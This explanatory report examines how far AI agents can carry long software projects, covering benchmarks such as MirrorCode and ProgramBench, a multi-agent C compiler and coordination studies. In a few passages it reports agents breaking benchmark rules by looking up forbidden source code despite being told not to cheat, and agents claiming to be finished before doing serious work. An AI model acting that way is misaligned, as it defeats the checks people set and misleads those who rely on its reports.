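Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard in a longer task. Two small open models worked through chains of arithmetic, at each step multiplying the last result by a number from one list and adding a number from another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew to 96 steps. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's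 drop and about half of gpt-oss-20b's.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and set steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, its error rate fell back to what it was on short tasks. Arithmetic by small models is weak evidence about a leading agent in a large codebase, but it suggests that a verified intermediate result can help both by removing past errors and by giving the next agent less to read.

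### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, checked every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved it with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

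Their system, MAKER, asks for each move separately. A copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER throws away answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning. It collects further answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the whole job succeeds with probability

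P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−n)

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. If each answer must lead by three votes before it is accepted, the formula puts the chance of making no mistakes at 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used this three-vote lead, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the job. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles, because two long answers seldom match exactly. The method is therefore practical only when someone can divide the work into very small pieces.

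Voting also fails on any step where a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of going to the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%. *LEAD* (2026) found that models' errors in long puzzles are concentrated on a few hard steps, and that a model consistently wrong on just one of them almost never finishes, even with majority voting. A milder case occurred in MAKER, where one move took 18 rounds to decide for no obvious reason.

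A long job does not always have to be split into tiny pieces. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a small model compute an MD5 digest, a kind of fingerprint for a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It used voting for the arithmetic but let the model see its previous reasoning, whereas MAKER withheld almost everything.

In both experiments, the procedure was known in advance and every step had one right answer. A software ticket has many acceptable solutions, so counting identical answers does not work. Copies of one model may also share a misunderstanding. If the request for a spreadsheet button doesn't mention a date format, five copies might all put the month first when the customers expect the day first. A test would catch this only if whoever wrote it knew what those customers expect.

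### Why recovery could make each doubling easier

Better checking could make the length of job an agent can complete grow faster than exponentially. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and catches and fixes 90% of its errors, has an even chance of completing about 690 steps. Catching 95% doubles that to about 1,390, and catching 97.5% doubles it again. Each doubling takes half as many percentage points of improvement as the one before, so if the catch rate rises by a steady number of points each year, each doubling also takes half as long. At 100%, errors would no longer limit how long a job the agent could complete.

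But the last errors may be much harder to catch than the first. If the share of errors that agents miss instead halves every year, the horizon doubles every year, so it grows only exponentially.

Some errors may also be impossible for an agent to detect. For example, a button may do what the ticket says but not what the customer needed, and every test will still pass. If 2% of errors leave no trace in any test or log, the agent can catch at most 98% of them, and checking can extend the horizon at most 50-fold. Agents that take over existing code also inherit test failures from earlier changes, and these can hide new failures.

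Other errors are easy to see but hard or impossible to undo. An agent may discover in the tenth month of a project that the program stores invoices the wrong way, when everything else already relies on that design. It may also email wrong invoices to thousands of people, and those emails can't be unsent. Checking for errors can also be expensive, as when the only way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a large model with it.

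One popular argument that growth in AI time horizons will accelerate is based not on error recovery but on the idea that a superintelligence would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up if superintelligence is ever to arrive. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that this partly assumes its conclusion, since the same premises could equally mean that the current trend does not lead to superintelligence. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* calls it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

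The faster growth since 2024 could have another cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the early-2026 data, links it to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts a slowdown once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets. A reader added that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was roughly on the earlier trend line, while its 50% horizon had jumped. In the simple formula, better recovery would lengthen both horizons by the same factor, so the jump probably had another cause.

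### Greenblatt's case for very long, checkable jobs

METR's mixed set of tasks may conceal faster progress on work that agents can check for themselves. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He means programs that are easy to test and need few new ideas. An agent can write a large set of tests for such a program, fix the code where they fail, and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. It will still get confused and make bad decisions, but the next round of tests usually exposes them. The tests may be wrong too, so several agents can write them separately, or one agent can keep improving them.

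Easy checking also helps before the agent starts work, because AI companies can train models on tasks that a computer can grade. But Greenblatt thinks agents benefit much more from being able to run the checks themselves during the job than from this training.

Greenblatt estimated that, at the start of March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on this kind of work, if the agents could spend about as much as the human work would cost. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. By the end of 2026 he expected 50% horizons of years to decades, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a job, an agent with a 50% horizon of one year would have a 90% horizon of about eight weeks. The gap he expected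 is much wider, mostly because some projects suit agents far better than others.

He believes that horizons on such work are already growing faster than exponentially, because mistakes are so easy to find and repair. This is partly why he roughly doubled his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Greenblatt also set agents to build two large programs, each of which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He first spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measurements and infrastructure, much of which he could reuse. The agents then worked almost entirely on their own and completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than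 the best open-source program of its kind.

By these figures, the agents did at most about a third of the work in either project, and possibly as little as 1%. The trials are good evidence that errors don't stop agents from making progress over months' worth of human work, but weaker evidence that agents can finish projects of several person-years. Greenblatt did not say what the programs were, so outsiders cannot check his estimates. However, the benchmarks MirrorCode and ProgramBench now test agents publicly on whole programs.

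The code was poor, and the agents often worked on the wrong things or said they were finished before attempting any serious improvement. Greenblatt had to remind them which measurements mattered and push them to continue. He also had to tell them to clean up their code, even though his instructions already asked for this. He later found methods that he thinks would have made most of the code acceptable. He also expects large gains from a person giving advice for fifteen minutes a day, because many of the mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. The agents could have noticed these mistakes too, but tests would not have revealed them.

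He expects the approach to work less well on programs that are hard to improve piece by piece, such as systems spread over many computers, like Scalyr, or software built around difficult algorithms. Greenblatt considers how often a builder has to understand the whole program, and how often it is enough to keep improving the parts, a core open question.

The agents also struggled when progress required ideas. In another trial, Greenblatt asked them to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily. Although the result was easy to check, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time making small adjustments and waiting for experiments to finish, and they were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

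## Whole programs built to a complete specification

Several public benchmarks now give an agent an empty folder and a full specification of what the finished program must do. Two of the four conditions therefore don't apply, because the agent doesn't have to work out what to build or keep changing the program as new requests arrive. It still has to catch its errors and make the parts fit together, over what could be weeks or months of work for a person.

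### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, uses existing programs as specifications. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 command-line programs, which take typed instructions and print text. They range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. The agent can run the original program with any input, but can't read its code or go online. It also gets the documentation, some example tests, and a tool it can use at any time to score its code on those tests.

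The new program has to print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, and a single wrong character fails a test. A program counts as solved only if it passes every one of its hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a table of the right answers. It also can't call the original program, because Epoch AI scores the new one in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current set-up.

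The best-known case is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a rarely used command for editing dates. That is a failure under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

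At 40 hours a week, the estimate of how long gotree would take a human is 80 to 680 hours. METR put the 50% horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, so gotree would take a human about 7 to 57 times that long. Greenblatt's guess that horizons on easily checked software are around 20 times METR's falls inside that range. But gotree is one program, which Epoch AI picked out as a success, and estimating a horizon would require many programs of similar length.

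The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that at the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. Every model could reliably rebuild the small programs, and none could rebuild any of the largest, though agents that failed usually passed at least 90% of the tests. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. It presumably failed, since no model rebuilt a program of that size.

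The current leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks. Epoch AI dropped the small programs and kept 15 medium and large ones, and the agent must write each in two languages, usually the popular Go and the much rarer Ada. The agent gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. The new scores can't be compared with the 56% at launch, which included the small programs. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

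The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorised each program. Agents rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed to rebuild others for which it did. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, but it may have improved them.

A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised another objection, that most of the programs are collections of standalone functions with little architecture, and each function is a small task of the kind that suits language models. That counts against MirrorCode as a test of software design. It also supports Cotra, since it would mean that a program that takes a person weeks can be a bundle of small tasks. The reader's description fits a toolkit of 40 separate commands quite well, but it fits an interpreter less well, because its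 parts all work on the same running program and have to keep that program's state consistent.

### ProgramBench, where the agent sees no tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic idea to 200 open-source programs. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code and include SQLite, a database inside most phones, and FFmpeg, which converts video. Again, the agent can run the original program but not read its code. It gets the documentation and chooses the programming language and code structure itself. The main difference is that the agent never sees the tests. Another agent wrote all of the roughly 249,000 tests by running each original program with many inputs and recording what the program did.

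In the May 2026 paper, none of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). The same model solved 56% of MirrorCode.

Program size can't fully explain the difference, because the median ProgramBench program has about 8,600 lines, roughly half as many as gotree. Effort differed far more, with Opus 4.7 spending an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task and $251 on gotree. It could have worked longer on the ProgramBench tasks, which allowed six hours and 1,000 steps, but agents across all nine models chose to submit their work in 98% of runs. Greenblatt also had trouble with agents that said they were finished too soon. An agent in MirrorCode can run the example tests and see that 300 still fail, whereas an agent in ProgramBench finds out that something is missing only if it thinks of a comparison to make with the original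 program.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offer some support for this explanation. On 11 May, the leaderboard on the benchmark's homepage, *ProgramBench* (2026), listed the model at three levels of reasoning effort. It passed 95% of the tests on 1.5% of programs at the default setting, 5% at high effort and 13.5% at the highest setting. At both of the higher settings it also rebuilt one program completely, the first full success on the benchmark.

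By October, the best near-full rate was about 70%, far higher than five months earlier, but that rate doesn't show how many programs were complete. A program with the median number of tests, 770, can fail 38 of them and still count as a near-full success. The program with the most tests can fail 732. The homepage includes a warning against reading much into near-full success, both for this reason and because even one failed test can indicate a serious fault.

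Full success is a severe standard, though, for the same reason that long chains of steps are fragile. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each test and that failures are independent. Its chance of passing all 770 is

0.99^770 ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,300. At 99.9% per test, the chance is 46%. Real failures cluster, because one missing feature fails a whole group of tests, so the true chances are better than this. But the calculation shows how full success can stay close to zero while near-full success climbs, and then rise suddenly.

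According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not properly evaluate Claude Fable 5 when it came out, because it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench it fell back to Opus 4.8 on every task, so its score there should be read with care.

Grading an agent on tests it has never seen also seems fair. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked all 200 sets of tests and found none that used an option missing from the documentation, so an agent could in principle have discovered every answer. A program like FFmpeg accepts more combinations of options than anyone could try, but deciding which inputs matter is part of the job, and a human engineer would face the same difficulty.

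Memorisation seems to play a limited role here as well. When agents had to write in a different language from the original, which makes recalled code less useful, both Opus models did worse but all three GPT models did slightly better. Agents did look for the original code when they had internet access. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, broke the rules on 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code, despite being told not to cheat.

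### Fewer files and longer functions

Agents also put most or all of their code in one file or a handful, and wrote far fewer functions (named pieces of code that do one job each) than people did. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared the originals with the 207 AI versions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median AI version had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Four representative models wrote between 10% and 29% as many functions as the originals had, and their functions were up to 62% longer.

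GPT-5.4, the extreme case, typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in about 40% of runs it never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 worked more like a person, adding code gradually and revising files an average of 18 times per run.

Some of the code is missing because features are missing, since a version that passes 75% of the tests doesn't do everything the original does. Agents also often wrote in Python, which needs fewer lines than C or Rust. The grading didn't reward good structure either. A program that nobody will ever change can reasonably be a single file, whereas the originals were on average the work of many people over several years. So the finding shows that agents don't organise a large program unprompted when only its behaviour counts, not that they can't. Greenblatt similarly had to keep telling his agents to clean up.

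### The same models on single issues and whole repositories

Testing the same models on individual tasks and whole programs allows a direct comparison. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a real problem report from an open-source project and has to change the existing code so that the project's tests pass. In NL2Repo-Bench, it gets an empty folder and a written description of a Python library, and has to write the entire repository. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores on both benchmarks.

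| Model | SWE-bench Verified | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.8 | 23.8 |
| The same Qwen model after training on whole repositories | 72.2 | 46.4 |

We can't subtract one column from the other because the two benchmarks treat partial success differently. A SWE-bench score is the percentage of issues the model fixed, with no credit for a partial fix. NL2Repo-Bench normally averages the share of tests that each repository passes, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the repositories were complete. If it counted only complete repositories, the scores in the second column would be lower and the contrast between tasks and programs would be larger.

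GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are nearly tied on single issues but 18.5 points apart on whole repositories. At least near the top of the scale, scores on single issues are therefore of little use to an employer choosing which model to trust with an entire program.

The last two rows come from an experiment that turned open-source projects into more than 10,000 exercises in rebuilding a repository, then trained a small model on successful attempts at about half of them. The model's score on whole repositories nearly doubled and passed GPT-5.5's, but on single issues it gained only 6.4 points and stayed well behind GPT-5.5. Newman could argue from this that building a whole program requires something more than fixing issues. If so, ordinary training can supply at least part of it, and the score on whole repositories was still rising when the exercises ran out.

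The same experiment gives a rough idea of how program size affects success. The experimenters ranked the exercises by how much code and how many outside libraries the original program used. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, fully succeeded in 23% of attempts on the smallest fifth and 13.4% on the largest fifth. Larger programs were harder, but success did not collapse at any size, at least among projects of under 40,000 lines.

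### Seventeen repositories, all or nothing

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted only complete successes. In each of its 17 tasks, the agent gets a written description of the product and a list of the commands and functions the tests will use. The agent has no original program to run and cannot see the tests. The projects include a parser for a common file format, a command-line toolkit and a navigation filter that estimates position from sensor readings.

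GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 15 of the 17. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 14. So by October 2026 the best agents could usually turn a full written specification into a complete working repository.

These repositories were fairly small, however. Astra took four hours and 13 minutes for all 17, or about 15 minutes each, at a cost of about $5 per repository. Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately chose the first 11 projects from well-known software that models had very likely seen in training, and they warn that success on them is probably inflated. Astra did about as well on the other six, solving five, but six projects are too few to show whether prior exposure inflated the results.

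The scaffold mattered as much as the choice between leading models. Astra solved 12 tasks in OpenCode, compared with 15 in another scaffold. Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode but 11 in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Each agent had only one recorded run per task, so luck explains some of these differences.

Across all 18 combinations of model and scaffold, 172 of 306 runs failed. In 95 of the failures, the program passed at least 90% of its tests. Another 51 produced no result to grade, usually because the agent hit the two-hour limit or stopped without submitting anything. A little more checking could fix the near misses. The agents that submitted nothing were mostly weaker models, and better checking wouldn't have helped them.

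### Copies of commercial products

Unlike most command-line programs and libraries, business software has to serve many people at once through a web page and follow rules about dates, money and permissions. The SWE-Marathon benchmark of 20 long tasks included five copies of such products but left their analysis for later. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia et al., 2026) expanded that part to 12 products, including Calendly (appointment booking), Shopify (online shops) and Google Docs.

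Experts wrote a detailed specification for each product and a model solution that passes every test. Half of the score comes from hidden tests of the server. For the other half, an agent opens the finished application in a browser and tries to complete ordinary tasks by clicking and typing. Eight models built each product three times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 74%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 73%. The weakest model scored 27%.

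The applications mostly looked finished. Users could log in, create records and open the pages they expected. But in 22 of the 24 Shopify copies, two customers who tried to buy the last item at the same moment both received a confirmed order. At least six of the eight models made this error in every copy they built. Of the 24 Calendly copies, 16 let two people book the same slot, and 18 offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward.

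Chauhan and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing the groups of tests that agents handled best and worst for each product. The average pass rates were 72% and 8% for Shopify, and 84% and 33% for Calendly. Choosing the two extremes guarantees a gap, and the averages include several weak models, so these figures overstate how badly the best agents did. The individual faults are more informative. For example, an agent that tries out its shop as one customer will never see the last item sold twice. To find that fault, it has to think of the case and then write a test with two customers.

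Other failures were in the connections between parts of a program. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a program for keeping track of customers, passed about 85% of the server tests but only about 14% of the browser checks. The agent had written the functions for contacts, deals and sales stages, but users couldn't reach them from the page. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes built pages that reported success when the server had saved nothing or saved the wrong thing.

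The agents got these results with a specification that covered the required behaviour. Unlike agents in MirrorCode, they had no running copy of the original program to compare their own program's output with. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to say how much that mattered.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

John Yang told Snorkel AI that a single, much larger experiment was a meaningful inspiration for ProgramBench. In that experiment, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. He wanted it to compile Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Carlini describes the set-up and its limits in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, with enough detail to separate the agents' contribution from his own.

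Each agent ran in an endless loop. It chose a problem, wrote a small file to claim it, worked on its own copy of the code, merged the result with the other agents' work, and began again in a new session with no memory of the last one. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access. The agents kept notes on the project's current state and on approaches that had failed. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000.

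The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiles FFmpeg and the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project.

Then progress stalled. An ordinary PC starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so for this step it calls GCC, the standard open-source compiler. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file the computer can run, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, the new compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of its optimisations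 off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself and put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected good test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, each new feature began to break old ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes. He kept test reports short so that they wouldn't overwhelm the agents, and added an option to run only a small sample of the tests, because an agent would otherwise spend hours running them.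 He also decided some of the internal design in advance and assigned agents to remove duplicated code, speed up the compiler and write documentation.

Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents began trying to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different one of the hundreds of failing tests. The kernel was a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files.

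Cotra used the compiler as an example of a months-long job that agents can already do. Carlini's account supports her, because most of the work could be divided into pieces small enough for an agent with no memory of earlier sessions. But the hardest part couldn't be divided until a person saw why the agents were stuck and found a way to split it. His method also required a finished C compiler to substitute for the missing parts, and someone building the first program of its kind would have no equivalent.

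Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and the long-term care of a system more important.

### When nobody has fixed the goal

Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the software should do. Running the program is far more reliable, because the result is immediate, consistent and correct by definition. At the invoicing company, a developer might ask whether the spreadsheet of unpaid invoices should include those that a customer has paid in part. Two colleagues could disagree, and the accountant who uses the spreadsheet might want something different from both. An agent that rebuilt gotree has shown that it can do weeks' worth of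 engineering when the original program settles every such question, but not that it can find the answers without such a program to run.

On the engineering alone, agents could do better with a vaguer goal than these scores suggest, because a vague goal can be easier to meet. No customer would reject gotree over one odd case in a rarely used command, and a company that wanted a compiler could let GCC handle the first moments of start-up. People who run real projects constantly save work by dropping requirements that turn out to be too difficult. To do this safely, they have to know which requirements nobody will miss, and an exact-match benchmark doesn't test that judgment.

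The evidence on how much agents depend on ready-made checks is mixed. Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode, where it could run example tests, than on ProgramBench, where it could only compare its work with the original program. But the best agents usually succeeded on Zero2Repo's small repositories without example tests or an original program. In the product copies, agents often broke rules they had in writing, and they will probably miss unwritten rules more often. A fairer comparison would keep the model and the program the same and change only the information the agents get. One group could run the original, another could read a full description, and a third would get a one-paragraph request, which is how most real software begins.

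Some real projects come with a complete specification, such as implementing a published standard or moving an old system to a new language. The invoicing company could use its present program as the reference and have agents rebuild it. Under MirrorCode's rules, a perfect copy would reproduce every mistake in the old program along with everything customers rely on. Before the work began, somebody would have to decide which behaviors were mistakes and which ones customers needed.

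## Dividing a project among agents and joining the parts

Several agents can work on one program at once, as they did on the C compiler, but their parts have to fit together. Human teams have the same problem, and much of the older theory of software engineering is about what causes it and how to limit it.

### Modules, organisations and communication paths

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The first gave each processing step its own module, a part of a program that someone can write and change separately. One module read the lines, and others rearranged them, sorted them and printed the result. All these modules relied on the same layout of the lines in memory, so anyone who changed the layout had to change nearly every module. In the second version, only one module depended on the layout. The others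 got their text by calling that module's functions, so a programmer could change the layout in one place.

Parnas's rule was to find the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hide each one inside one module. Other programmers then need to know only the module's interface, which is the functions they can call and what those functions do. They can also start sooner, because they need to agree on only a short list of functions instead of every detail of the data. If one module in the invoicing company's program handles storage, an agent can write the spreadsheet export without knowing how the program stores an invoice.

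The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. In one of his examples, a research firm assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ended up with five phases and the ALGOL compiler with three. By the same logic, someone who gives ten agents a folder each has already decided part of the program's architecture, perhaps without noticing.

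Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known warning in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the system from colleagues who are already behind, someone has to divide the work again, and everybody has more people to keep informed. If each of *n* people has to coordinate with each of the others, the number of communication paths is

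n(n − 1)/2

or 3 for three people, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. This is a worst case. Good modules make most of the paths unnecessary, since the author of the export never has to talk to the author of the login page.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) counted the messages sent in teams of up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. When each agent held part of the specification for one function, pairs sent about 6 messages per run, teams of four sent 29 and teams of eight sent 71. When each agent handled consecutive steps of a calculation, messages grew with almost the square of team size, as Brooks's formula suggests. But much of this growth came from an early round of introductions, and it didn't continue in the largest teams. On a 16-step calculation, teams of four sent 21 messages, while teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47, because the largest teams mostly addressed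 everyone at once. These counts slightly understate communication in the large teams, since a broadcast counts as one message even if fifteen agents have to read it.

### What larger systems cost

Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO (1981), estimates how much work a program takes from its size:

effort = a × size^b

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. For software that has to meet tight constraints, such as flight control, Boehm set *a* to 3.6 and *b* to 1.2. Ten separate systems of 10,000 lines each then take

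10 × 3.6 × 10^1.2 ≈ 570 person-months

while one system of 100,000 lines takes

3.6 × 100^1.2 ≈ 900 person-months

The amount of code is the same in both cases. In the formula, the extra 330 person-months, or 58%, are the effort of making the ten parts into one system. If a project were exactly the sum of its tasks, *b* would be 1 and there would be no extra effort.

The evidence that *b* is above 1 is not very strong. Boehm had data on 63 projects, and for small teams doing familiar work he set *b* at only 1.05, which cuts the penalty for size to 12%. COCOMO's successor allows values from about 0.91 to 1.23, depending on factors such as how well the team works together. Rajiv Banker and Chris Kemerer found in 1989 that productivity often rose with project size up to a point and then fell. In 2002 Barbara Kitchenham showed that researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from much the same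 data because they used different methods. Databases of finished projects also leave out projects that collapsed, and if those were mostly large, the true penalty for size is higher than estimated.

Part of the penalty should be smaller for agents. A new engineer may need months to learn a system, while an agent can read a module in minutes, and copies of one model at least start with the same habits. Another part doesn't depend on who does the work, because a larger program has more pairs of parts that can interfere with each other. COCOMO can't separate the two because Boehm only had data from projects by human teams. Agents also add a cost, since each new one has to read enough of the project to start work, and that uses tokens that have to be paid for.

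Even at *b* = 1.2, greater size makes a project more expensive but not impossible. A company could easily accept a 58% surcharge if agents were much cheaper than people. But COCOMO describes teams that did eventually join their parts together, and it is less clear that agents will.

### When each agent knows only its own part

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) set 652 tasks in which two agents each added one feature to the same open-source library. The two features were always compatible, but in 77% of tasks the human-written solutions changed overlapping code. Each agent worked on its own copy, saw only its own feature, and could message the other at any time. At the end, a program merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

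Across five models, pairs of agents succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that did both jobs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best alone but had the largest drops when paired. Their pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent.

Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. This reduced merge conflicts, where two agents edit the same lines, but didn't raise the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines, and much worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case they divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values that would pass between their parts of the code. In 42% of the 50 failed runs that Khatua and colleagues read closely, one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.

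On a small sample of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would occur even without coordination problems if each added agent also added a feature that could fail. If features failed independently, a 68.6% success rate with two agents would imply 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates are well below that, so agents in the larger teams probably interfered with each other's work.

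The agents in *The Specification Gap* by Chacón Sartori (2026) couldn't talk to each other. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the functions in a class, which is a group of functions that share data. To provoke disagreements, Chacón Sartori told one copy to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries (tables that find a value by its key). Neither could see the code that set up the shared data. When the agents had full descriptions of the functions, the joined halves passed 58.2% of the tests. When they had only the functions' names and arguments, the joined halves passed 24.6%.

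Detailed specifications help agents work together, but they help a single agent almost as much. With less detail, the score of an agent that wrote the whole class alone fell from 88.6% to 55.8%. Splitting the work lowered the score by about 30 points however much detail the specifications gave. When both agents could see the set-up lines, the average loss shrank to 16 points, and the opposing instructions may account for much of what remained. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar gap.

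A third agent, given the two incompatible halves and the full descriptions, could repair the classes. Its versions passed 88.9% of the tests, matching the single agent. It may have largely rewritten each class, in which case one agent was doing the whole job again.

In a large company, several developers may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about the others. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 155 pairs of requests. In the complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface. They don't if, for example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the contradictory pairs, both agents have to rewrite the same code. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while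 another might want it in descending order. Both can get what they want only if someone writes a version that does both.

One Claude Opus 4.8 agent that had both requests succeeded on 86% of complementary pairs and 62% of contradictory ones. Two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded on 57% and 16%. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each change passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets. Three open-weight models, each tested in two scaffolds, also did worse with two agents than with one. Their average success fell from 72% to 53% on complementary pairs and from 60% to 19% on contradictory ones.

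Telling the agents about each other hardly helped, and the best messaging system only brought them to 77% and 32%. Letting one agent finish before the other began worked better, reaching 77% and 54% at about the same cost as working in parallel. Giving one agent both requests and having it delegate each to a subagent reached 77% and 58%. Most of the loss therefore came from no agent seeing both requests before the code was written, and only a little from having two agents write it.

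These figures probably overstate how much trouble parallel work would cause a real team. Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs of requests that interact, and most pairs of changes to a large codebase don't. Their agents also couldn't fix their code after the merge. At the invoicing company, a developer whose change clashed with a colleague's would update her copy, fix the clash and try again, much like the second agent when the two took turns.

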